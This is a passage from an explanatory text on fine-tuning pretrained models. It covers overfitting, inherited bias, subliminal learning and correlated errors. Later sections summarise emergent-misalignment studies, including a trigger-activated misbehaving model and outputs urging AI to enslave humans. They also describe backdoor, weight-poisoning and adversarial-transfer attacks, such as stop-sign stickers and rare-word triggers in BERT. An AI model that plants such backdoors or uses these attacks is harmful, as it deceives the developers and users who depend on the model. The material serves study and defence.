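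Their result is an exception to the idea that pre-training prevents overfitting, but it doesn't carry over easily to the team's case. COCO has over 100,000 training images, and people have marked the position and outline of every object in them, so a tenth of it still holds far more information than the team's 3,700 yes-or-no labels. ImageNet's labels also give the contents of a picture but not their positions, which object detection depends on.

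### Knowledge, objective or starting point

A checkpoint might help because it contains facts about the world, because its training objective forced it to learn useful patterns, or because its weights are easier to train from. He et al. found that longer training made up for the lack of a checkpoint, which points mostly to the third explanation.

Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, removed outside knowledge by pre-training language models on only the text of the dataset they would later classify, without its labels, much as the 2010 experiments had done with digits. Across ten classification datasets, this worked about as well as pre-training on books and Wikipedia, though the outside corpus was 10 to 500 times larger. It did better on seven datasets with one type of model and on five with another. On those tasks, much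 of the benefit therefore came from the objective of filling in missing words or detecting altered ones. The method needs a reasonable amount of text, and 3,700 short pairs might be too few. It also gave only part of the usual benefit on tasks such as answering questions about a passage.

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, went further and used no human language in pre-training. He fed random characters through neural networks with random weights and pre-trained a model on the output. Random characters alone contain nothing to learn, but the networks impose patterns on them, such as characters that keep recurring within one string. A model that learns to spot recurring characters in one string can do the same in others. Bloem reports that fine-tuning such a model on real data, including natural language and code, converged faster and generalised better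 than starting without pre-training. The pre-training data contained no facts about the world, so the benefit must have come from something else, possibly general habits of prediction or weights whose size and arrangement make training easier. Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments with scrambled images, described earlier, suggest that the size and arrangement of the weights do help, at least with training speed.

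Another way to isolate the effect of the objective is to change the labels but keep the images the same. In *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024) pre-trained an image model on a large version of ImageNet with coarser or finer categories, then fine-tuned it on the standard version. Finer categories gave better results. A network can tell cats from dogs by the shape of their ears, but to tell a poodle from other dogs it must also learn about fur, which helps later when a photograph doesn't show the ears. Hong and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-layer network. But finer labels also contain more information, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of the objective from the effect of knowledge.

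Knowledge still matters. Pre-training on random strings would not teach a model that "invoice" and "bill" can mean the same thing, and the team's pairs would teach it very few such facts.

### Overlap with other regularisers

If pre-training regularises, other regularisers should have less left to do. Kobyzev, Jafari and colleagues (2022), in *Do we need Label Regularization to Fine-tune Pre-trained Language Models?*, tested this with methods that soften the labels. Label smoothing, the simplest, replaces a label $q$ with

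$$q' = (1 - \alpha)\,q + \alpha u$$

where $u$ gives every answer the same probability. With two answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for a matching pair falls from 1 to 0.95, so the model gains nothing by becoming ever more certain. Knowledge distillation uses the predictions of a larger trained model in place of $u$.

On seven language tasks, a pretrained model with 82 million weights averaged 79.8 with plain fine-tuning and 79.9 with distillation, the best of the softening methods. The same network trained from random weights went from 60.6 to 61.5. To check for chance, the researchers repeated one task, rating film reviews on a five-point scale, with eight random seeds. Neither of the two methods they tested made a significant difference to the pretrained model ($p = 0.46$ and $0.94$), but both did when the network was trained from random weights ($p = 0.01$). That is about as low as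 this test can go with eight seeds, and it means the difference was in the same direction for every seed.

The overlap is only partial. On small colour photographs, the best softening method added 1.1 points to a network trained from random weights and 0.8 to a pretrained one. One small GPT-2 model gained about 0.8 points on the language tasks when it learned from its own earlier predictions, more than the spread between seeds. The networks with random weights used settings chosen for the pretrained ones, so they may have had more room to improve than properly tuned networks would.

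### Training for longer

Earlier sections treated a short fine-tuning run as regularisation. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, found a case where stopping early does harm. Models that compare two sentences often learn to count the words the sentences share. This works for most training pairs, but it fails on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", which use the same words but mean different things.

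The researchers fine-tuned models for either one or six epochs, then tested them on sentence pairs that share many words. The shared words suggested the right answer in half of these pairs and the wrong answer in the other half. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Epochs | Ordinary held-out data | Shared words point to right answer | Shared words mislead |
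|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |

BERT-large becomes far better on the misleading pairs while its ordinary score hardly changes, so a team using early stopping could easily have stopped after one epoch without discovering the improvement.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on shared words by the difference between the last two columns. For BERT-base, the difference falls from 93.7 points to 18.5, but nearly half of the drop comes from getting more of the easy pairs wrong. The average of the two columns rises only from about 50% to 53%, so the smaller model has mostly gone from following a bad rule to guessing. The larger model's average rises from 59% to 75%, a real improvement.

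Longer training helped less on the team's own task, identifying paraphrases. RoBERTa-large's score on the misleading pairs rose from 19.0% to 23.9%, compared with about 92% on ordinary pairs. Training ELECTRA, another pretrained model, for six epochs made almost no difference to how well it judged whether a passage answers a question.

### Failed runs on small datasets

Some fine-tuning runs fail to train, such as the CoLA runs in the Mixout experiments that did no better than chance. Researchers had blamed such failures on small datasets or on the model forgetting what it learned in pre-training.

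In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a more mundane cause in the optimiser. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Both averages start at zero, and the second rises more slowly, so early steps are too large unless the software corrects for this. BERT's makers released a version without the correction. With the usual settings and a steady gradient, the first step is about three times too large and the twelfth nearly seven times. Step 350, where the team's run would end, is still 1.8 times too large. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start offsets some of this.

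Zhang and colleagues also found that three epochs were often too few, and that resetting the top few layers to random values could help, perhaps because those layers are too specialised in guessing missing words. The resetting result fits poorly with the view that fine-tuning should stay as close as possible to the checkpoint. With these changes, methods such as Mixout helped considerably less.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, agreed about the optimiser but argued against both older explanations. The failed runs had high *training* loss, so they had not overfitted. Their gradients had become too small for the lower layers to learn. Small datasets seemed to be at fault mainly because they get fewer training steps in a fixed number of epochs. When they trained on a small sample for as many steps as on the full dataset, most of the instability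 went away. They recommend a small learning rate, the missing correction and 20 epochs.

Successful fine-tuning runs with nearly the same training loss could still differ noticeably on new data. Pre-training narrows the range of solutions that fine-tuning reaches, but the result also depends on the random seed.

### Distorted features and memorised labels

Fine-tuning can also damage what the checkpoint already does well. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the new output layer. Averaged across ten image datasets, fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on images like those in the training set, but about 7 points less accurate on images from a different source.

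A linear model shows why. Let the score be $v^\top B x$, where $x$ is the input, $B$ the pretrained layer and $v$ the new output layer. With a squared loss, the gradient for $B$ from one example is

$$2\,(v^\top B x - y)\,v x^\top$$

This changes how $B$ treats inputs that resemble $x$, but not inputs at right angles to every training example. The output layer $v$ is random at the start, so the error is large and $B$ changes a lot to suit it. Then $v$ adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged features of unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues trained the output layer first and then fine-tuned everything, which did better than ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The team could try this with almost no extra compute.

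Pretrained models can still memorise wrong labels if they are trained for long enough. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT to find names in text after corrupting some of the labels. It first learned the general pattern, then hardly changed for several epochs, and only later began to memorise the corrupted examples. A team therefore has plenty of time to stop training, but the later memorisation makes the advice to train for 20 epochs riskier when the labels are unreliable. The same models also did badly on types of name that appeared only a few times, so resistance to noise may make it harder to learn from rare, correct examples.

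### Too much pre-training

Longer pre-training usually gives a better base model, but it can make the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The checkpoint that had seen 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion.

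Their explanation is that long pre-training makes the weights more sensitive, so the same change to them does more damage. Adding random noise to the weights had a similar effect to fine-tuning, which suggests that no particular dataset causes the problem. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning can delay the problem, but the model may then learn less of the new task.

The newest checkpoint in a series may not be the best one to fine-tune, and comparing two or three on the actual task takes little effort. But this is not a reason to look for undertrained checkpoints. OLMo-1B was trained on thousands of tokens per weight, and larger models are usually trained on far fewer. Chen and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate more noise also suggests that the problem may come later for them. The pre-training method also matters, since Han and colleagues got models that fine-tuned better simply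 by raising the weight decay.

### Changes outside the task

The team measures its generalisation gap on sentence pairs, which does not show what else fine-tuning has changed. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measured one such change, the rise in a model's loss on its original pre-training data. The loss rose more with larger fine-tuning sets because they need more steps and move the model further from its base. Mixing some of the original data into fine-tuning reduced this forgetting, but a team can do this only if it has data like the publisher's.

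Fine-tuning can also cause damage much more surprising than forgetting. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The examples contained no discussion of ethics, politics or AI. Afterwards, the model's output sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of open-ended questions were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's.

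Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The effect apparently came from what the code implied about whoever would supply it without being asked, rather than from the code itself. The model also still refused many harmful requests, which distinguishes it from a model that has simply lost its safety training.

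The 20% figure comes from questions the researchers chose that brought the behaviour out, and the behaviour was weaker in some of the other models they tried. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, then got rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. They saw the behaviour in models as small as half a billion parameters, and could produce it with a single rank-1 adapter. Like the 13-parameter result on school mathematics, this suggests that the checkpoint already contained most of what fine-tuning brought out.

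*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, provides more direct evidence for this. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o associated with morally dubious characters in its pre-training text. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened the pattern, and suppressing it reduced the misaligned behaviour. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore the model, so the problem can be easy to fix once someone notices it.

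This misbehaviour is hard to notice. A developer who tested Betley and colleagues' model on new coding requests would have found that it wrote insecure code, as it had in training, with hardly any generalisation gap. The team's classifier can output only "match" or "no match", so it has little opportunity to produce anything alarming, but a company that fine-tunes a chat model on a few thousand customer messages has more to check. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular string. Without that string, even their own open-ended questions rarely revealed anything wrong.

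## Flaws and traits inherited from a shared checkpoint

Staying close to the checkpoint limits overfitting, but it should also preserve the checkpoint's faults. If the team's pretrained model links "surgeon" with "he", and none of the 3,700 pairs mentions a surgeon, training is unlikely to remove the link. This can happen without anyone tampering with the checkpoint, although people who plant backdoors rely on the same persistence.

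Two studies from 2022 appear to conflict on how much bias fine-tuned models inherit from a pretrained checkpoint. One found that biases from pre-training persisted in image models after fine-tuning, while the other traced most of the bias in fine-tuned language models to the fine-tuning data.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) first studied a bias they had introduced deliberately. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels correct and pre-trained a ResNet-18 network on the modified dataset. They then trained the network on other image datasets, which contained no yellow squares, and counted how often adding a square to an image changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

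On every dataset tested, the square caused more mistakes in networks fine-tuned from the biased checkpoint than in those fine-tuned from a clean one. The effect was strongest when only the last layer was trained and weaker when the whole network was trained. Under full fine-tuning, it was weaker in architectures other than ResNet-18. Adding squares to random images in the new dataset removed the bias, but only when all the layers were trained.

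More natural biases also survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, every dog in the pre-training photographs appeared with a person and no cat did. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on 485 cats and 485 dogs in photographs without people, but its predictions still depended heavily on whether a person was present. Another experiment started with an ordinary ImageNet network, which tends to predict "chain-link fence" whenever an image contains a chain-like pattern. The researchers fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, none of them fences. Overlaying the pattern on the test images shifted the network's predictions towards one category. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were unaffected.

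Both of these biases remained after full fine-tuning, the second after training on 50,000 examples. Fine-tuning doesn't remove a fault that the data doesn't cover, even when the dataset is large.

### When the fine-tuning data matter more

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks. One was sorting more than 400,000 online biographies, with the pronouns removed, into 28 occupations. The other was judging whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, using almost 130,000 examples. They measured how much more often the first model recognised a man's occupation than a woman's (going by the original pronouns), and how often the second flagged harmless comments as toxic when they mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people.

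They then altered the checkpoint before fine-tuning. Replacing its weights with random ones hardly changed the pattern of bias across occupations, which suggests that the checkpoint wasn't the main source of that bias. The correlation between the two versions was 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the toxicity task. Subtracting the directions associated with gender from the word representations didn't help either. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

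A regression across all these versions linked the bias mainly to the fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's recognition rate to men's. Reducing the checkpoint's own bias by as much as the correction had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The checkpoint mattered more in the toxicity task than it had here. One standard deviation more negative sentiment towards a group in the checkpoint was associated with a 3.7% rise in false alarms, compared with 6.3% for a 10% increase in the share of toxic comments among those mentioning the group.

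Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned one of the groups, and the result connects their study to Salman's. A model trained from random weights lost its old pattern of bias (correlation 0.09), but the pretrained model kept it (correlation 0.93) and classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Without examples to learn from, it apparently relied on associations from pre-training.

So the two studies are compatible. A checkpoint's bias should survive when the new data are unrelated to it. If there are enough relevant data, they largely determine the final model's bias, which is a problem when those data are themselves biased.

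The number of fine-tuning examples needed to overwrite an inherited bias depends on the task. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pre-trained one image network to tell men from women and others on less gendered tasks, then fine-tuned them all to recognise features of faces. With 1,024 images, the gendered checkpoint produced a more biased classifier for four of 11 features. Its extra bias disappeared with about 512 images for earrings, but took about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The team's 3,700 pairs are in the same range, but results for faces are not a reliable guide to the number needed for sentences.

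Small changes to the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the gap in false positive rates between men and women. In one dataset, where women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, the gap was 46 percentage points. Raising women's share to 30% cut it to 27 points with no loss of performance. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and performance fell slightly.

Wang and Russakovsky think Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the whole explanation, since the people and fence biases survived even when no layers were frozen. A more important reason is probably that Wang and Russakovsky's data included both men and women, so the network was trained on examples that contradicted its bias.

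Rebalancing may be harder with text. When Steed and colleagues evened out the pronouns in each occupation, the bias stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94. They point out that resampling changes how many biographies of each kind the model sees, but not how people write them.

### Biases in general-purpose models

The instruction data a company uses to fine-tune a chat model covers many subjects, and few of the examples will address any particular bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. Each dataset had about 350,000 examples, and they used three random seeds. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

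Models that shared a base had more similar bias patterns than models that shared instruction data. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the base explains only some of the variation. The same tendency appeared in models that other people had made from Llama 2 and Mistral.

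Many users only write prompts and never fine-tune, which leaves every weight unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compared how strongly four models linked 40 occupations with men or women, with and without task instructions. The correlation between the two conditions was at least 0.94 for every model, but correlation doesn't capture the size of a bias. In the largest Llama model tested, prompting cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, though much the same occupations remained linked with men and with women.

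### Adversarial inputs from a public base model

A derived model can also inherit weaknesses that attackers exploit without tampering with the checkpoint. One such weakness is vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model produce a wrong output. Finding one usually requires access to the model's weights or many queries, but when a private model is derived from a public one, the attacker can do most of the search on the public model.

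Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with image classifiers. Suppose a company copies the first $K$ layers of a public model, freezes them and trains only the rest. The attacker wants the company's model to mistake image $x$ for another image, $x_t$. Write $T_K(x)$ for the output of layer $K$. The attacker searches the public model for an altered image $x'$ that solves

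$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert T_K(x') - T_K(x_t)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x', x) < P$$

where $d$ measures visible distortion and $P$ keeps it too small for a person to notice. The company's own layers see only what comes out of layer $K$. If $x'$ and $x_t$ look the same there, the model has to give both the same label, whatever the company trained it on.

The table shows how often the attack produced the chosen wrong answer, and how often a similar attack produced any wrong answer.

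| Task | Layers frozen | Chosen wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

It makes sense that the attack weakens as training changes more of the copied layers, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Ordinary adversarial images, made to change the public model's final answer, fooled the private models less than 0.3% of the time. The weakness lies in the shared layers rather than the public model's last layer, which the company replaces.

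*Headless Horseman* (2020) reports a similar attack that uses only the shared layers and needs no knowledge of the private model's labels. The attack lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by over 40%.

Keeping the name of the base model secret gives little protection if nearly all its layers are frozen. Wang and colleagues made test images that cause a particular public model's last frozen layer to output almost nothing. A private model built on that public model gives an unusually even spread of scores for these images. A few such queries identified the right base for all seven private models they tried.

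This is a problem for a small team, because freezing layers is also a good way to avoid overfitting. On the face task, the classifier got 98.55% of images right with all but the last layer frozen and only 75.85% with full fine-tuning. The team's sentence classifier trains every layer, which should reduce the risk, but its weights may still be close enough to the public ones for some attacks to work on both.

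For language models, the usual concern is a string of text that makes a model ignore its safety training. Researchers have found such strings on open models and used them successfully on others, including some whose weights they couldn't see. A shared base should make a string more likely to transfer. But strings sometimes transfer between models with different bases too, so success against a derived model doesn't prove that it inherited the weakness.

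### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often fine-tune one model on text written by another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others reported that this can pass on traits that appear nowhere in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

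They did not see the effect when the teacher and student had different base models. The reason is easiest to follow if the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student. Suppose both start from weights $w_0$, and training has moved the teacher a small distance in direction $u$. Let $J$ be the matrix that shows how the model's outputs on some input change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Ju$. If the student takes one small gradient step to match them, with a squared-error loss, it moves in the direction $J^\top J u$. The overlap between this and the teacher's direction is

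$$u^\top J^\top J u = \lVert Ju\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same checkpoint, and fine-tuning changes the teacher's weights by $u$. If the student is then trained to imitate the teacher's outputs, its first small gradient step has an inner product with $u$ that is approximately proportional to a square. A square can't be negative, so the step doesn't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. Training on numbers generated by a teacher that likes cats can therefore pull the student towards liking cats. The argument fails if the student started from unrelated weights, because $u$ would mean nothing in its weight space. Cloud et al. proved a result of this kind.

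The argument does not show that the effect is large, since the overlap could be close to zero. It also applies only to a single small step and to a teacher whose weights were altered, whereas the teacher in the number experiment was only given different instructions.

Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models with 10,000 number sequences per dataset. They found the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, for example rank 8 for the cat preference and rank 64 for the eagle preference, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. They suggest that at some ranks the adapter can match the teacher's numbers only through changes that also produce the preference.

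The prompt mattered just as much. Qwen normally runs with a short instruction containing its name. A student trained with that instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the instruction at test time, the figure fell to 12.9%.

"Artifact" may be too strong a word, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune and many users leave the default instruction in place. Cloud and others also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, which they fine-tuned through a service that doesn't disclose its method. Still, these results suggest that subliminal learning spreads traits unreliably. A team that trains on another model's output would be sensible to check whether the two models share a base, since filtering the text may not be enough to stop traits from spreading.

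### The same mistakes in many places

When many organisations build on one checkpoint, its faults may repeatedly harm the same people. Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. A qualified person who applies to all three has a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all of them if the errors are independent, and a 10% chance if the errors are identical, although each employer's software is equally accurate in both cases.

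Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, calls this outcome homogenisation and proposes that sharing components, such as training data or a pretrained model, makes it worse. Tests on standard fairness datasets clearly supported this for shared training data. The results for shared pretrained models were mixed and depended on how each user adapted the model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) adds that a more accurate algorithm need not improve decisions on average once everybody adopts it.

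Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models from Hugging Face on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. It was also higher between more accurate models, so this problem may not fade as models improve.

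Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement between models' wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more likely to be chosen than others. If 90% of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong answer, two unrelated models that both miss it will agree about 81% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates a separate baseline for each question from the answers of all the other models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. They all chose the same wrong answer on some of these questions and were split on others.

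Whatever the cause, correlated errors limit what a user gains by asking several models and taking the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried this with 15 models. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. If each model had been right 70% of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 95% of the time.

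### Shared weights or shared data?

These measurements don't show how much of the overlap comes from shared checkpoints. Models from one developer often share training data and methods as well as weights, and models from different developers learn from much of the same public web. The role of weights is fairly clear in one case, where a Llama model that handles images and the text-only model it was built on gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong.

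Other experiments better separate the effects of a shared checkpoint from those of shared fine-tuning data. Steed and colleagues found nearly the same bias across occupations whether they fine-tuned from pretrained or random weights, so shared fine-tuning data can produce shared faults without a shared checkpoint. In subliminal learning, however, training on numbers generated by a teacher model affects a student with the same base as the teacher but not one with a different base. Itzhak and colleagues also found that the base mattered more than the instruction data, but their two bases differed in design and pre-training data as well as in weights. A cleaner test would be to pre-train the same design twice on the same corpus from different random weights, then compare the errors of models derived from each.

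For now, shared weights seem to matter most for behaviour that the fine-tuning data don't address. Choosing a different base model from everyone else may reduce the overlap in errors, but it won't make the errors independent.

### Can one fix reach everyone?

There is still a good case for sharing a checkpoint. A popular one has thousands of users who may notice its faults, and its publisher can correct a fault once instead of leaving every team to find it alone. For most teams, the alternative is to train from random weights, which would make failures more varied but also more frequent. On the toxicity task, the model trained this way was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one.

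Evidence is mixed on whether a bias fix carries over to fine-tuned models. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that a language model trained to reduce bias on one set of tasks produced less biased models when its output layer was replaced and it was fine-tuned on new tasks without further correction. The correction that Steed and colleagues applied to word representations did not carry over. A fix may need to change how the model uses words in a task, and even then a team's own data can bring the bias back.

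It is unclear how closely users examine the checkpoints they download, and many may assume that somebody else has checked. Attackers can also study a popular checkpoint, and a weakness they find there is more useful to them because it may work against many private models.

Fixing a shared checkpoint doesn't fix the models already derived from it. Each team has to hear about the new version, download it and repeat its fine-tuning. A team that started from a quantised copy of a merged model may not know that its base had the fault.

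## Backdoors in weights and poisoned training data

Most of the faults described in the previous section got into checkpoints by accident. An attacker can also add faults on purpose, either by altering a finished checkpoint and republishing it or by planting text that an honest developer later trains on.

To alter weights, an attacker needs a copy of the model, enough computing power to train it a little more, and a way to get the altered model to users. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, suggest that the attacker could pretend to host a mirror of a standard model or offer a version supposedly specialised for some field. The attacker controls every weight and can test the backdoor before releasing the model. The team that downloads it sees normal scores. If the original publisher has posted a checksum, a short code computed from the file's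 contents, the team can use it to detect changes in a supposedly exact copy. A checksum doesn't help with a model presented as a fine-tuned version, because its weights should differ from the original.

To poison training data, an attacker only needs to publish text where a developer's web crawler will collect it. They don't need to know the model's design or how the developer will train it, but they can't test the result until the model is released. A team that downloads the weights from a reputable publisher gets the genuine file, and the checksum matches because nobody changed the file after training. Finding the poisoned text would require searching the training corpus, which many publishers don't release and nobody could read in full.

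The two attacks therefore call for different defences. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signed files and reproducible builds against tampering with model files, but a signature would still be valid on a model trained on poisoned data. Against planted data, they recommend records of the data's origin, scans for poisoned examples and private held-out tests.

### Stickers on stop signs

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a user who gets a network from someone else and accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out images, so a backdoored network has to pass that test.

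The first experiment used handwritten digits. The attacker wanted the network to answer with the next digit up whenever an image had a small bright mark in the corner. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for a clean network, and gave the attacker's answer for more than 99% of the marked ones.

They then trained networks to tell apart three kinds of American traffic sign, but to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it.

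| Sticker | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. A careful user might have suspected the network with the bomb trigger, because its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the clean network, but the networks with the other two triggers would probably not have raised suspicion.

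Next, they adapted a backdoored network trained on American signs to Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images. It classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network adapted from a clean base. When the signs had the trigger on them, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the network with the clean base scored 70.2%. Strengthening the backdoor lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones. In this experiment the trigger caused mistakes but did not let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gave.

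This is a fairly easy test for the attacker, since Gu and colleagues retrained only the last three layers, and fine-tuning can't remove anything from layers it doesn't change.

### Rare words in BERT

Kurita and colleagues tried the harder case by putting backdoors into BERT and then fine-tuning all its weights on clean data, with the settings that BERT's developers recommend. The triggers were rare strings of letters such as "cf". Adding them to a text was meant to make the final classifier label a negative film review as positive, a toxic comment as harmless or a spam email as legitimate.

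They made the backdoor with later fine-tuning in mind. In some experiments the attacker had the dataset that the user would fine-tune on, and in others only a public dataset for a similar task. The table gives results for their most effective method. The flip rate is the percentage of negative, toxic or spam texts containing the trigger that the classifier put in the attacker's chosen category. The last column gives accuracy for reviews and, for the other two tasks, an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

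| Task | Attacker's data | Flip rate | Score on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | No attack | 4.2 | 92.9 |
| Film reviews | User's dataset | 100 | 92.3 |
| Film reviews | Other reviews (three datasets) | 100 | 92.2 to 92.4 |
| Toxic comments | No attack | 7.3 | 80.2 |
| Toxic comments | User's dataset | 100 | 79.3 |
| Toxic comments | Other comments (two datasets) | 96.7 to 100 | 80.7 to 80.9 |
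| Spam | No attack | 0.4 | 99.0 |
| Spam | User's dataset | 57.8 | 98.8 |
| Spam | Other emails | 60.5 | 68.8 |

The attack nearly always worked on reviews and comments, and users could not have detected it from the classifier's score on ordinary text. On spam emails, the backdoor worked only a little more than half the time, even with 30 trigger words in each email. When the attacker lacked the user's spam dataset, the classifier became so bad that any user would notice. The researchers suspect that spam emails contain so many obvious signs of spam that a few odd words can't outweigh them.

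The trigger can look normal. One test used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. The flip rate was again 100%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92%. In principle, a company could use such a backdoor to make sentiment software treat any mention of the company as favourable.

The backdoor can sometimes survive fine-tuning without special preparation. A cruder method, which trained the model on poisoned examples without accounting for the later fine-tuning, also flipped every review in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it flipped only 14.5%, and accuracy fell to 83.1%.

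### Why fine-tuning leaves the trigger alone

To see why a backdoor survives, write $L_B$ for a loss that is low when the model gives the attacker's answer to inputs with the trigger, and $L$ for the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Kurita and colleagues point out that one small step of gradient descent on $L$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the backdoor loss by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_B \cdot \nabla L$$

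Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor only if this quantity is positive, meaning that a step that helps with the user's task also makes the attacker's answer less likely. Suppose the trigger is "cf" and it never occurs in the team's 3,700 pairs. The numbers that represent "cf" in the first layer then get no gradient from the data, like those for "tonne" in the earlier example. The weights in other layers change, but any damage this does to the backdoor is a side effect, because no example trains the model to ignore "cf".

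The team's held-out pairs don't contain "cf" either, so a small generalisation gap says nothing about the backdoor.

A common word would make a poor trigger. If the attacker chose "the", ordinary text would set off the backdoor and users would soon notice. Fine-tuning would also tend to overwrite it, because nearly every example would contain the trigger along with a correct label.

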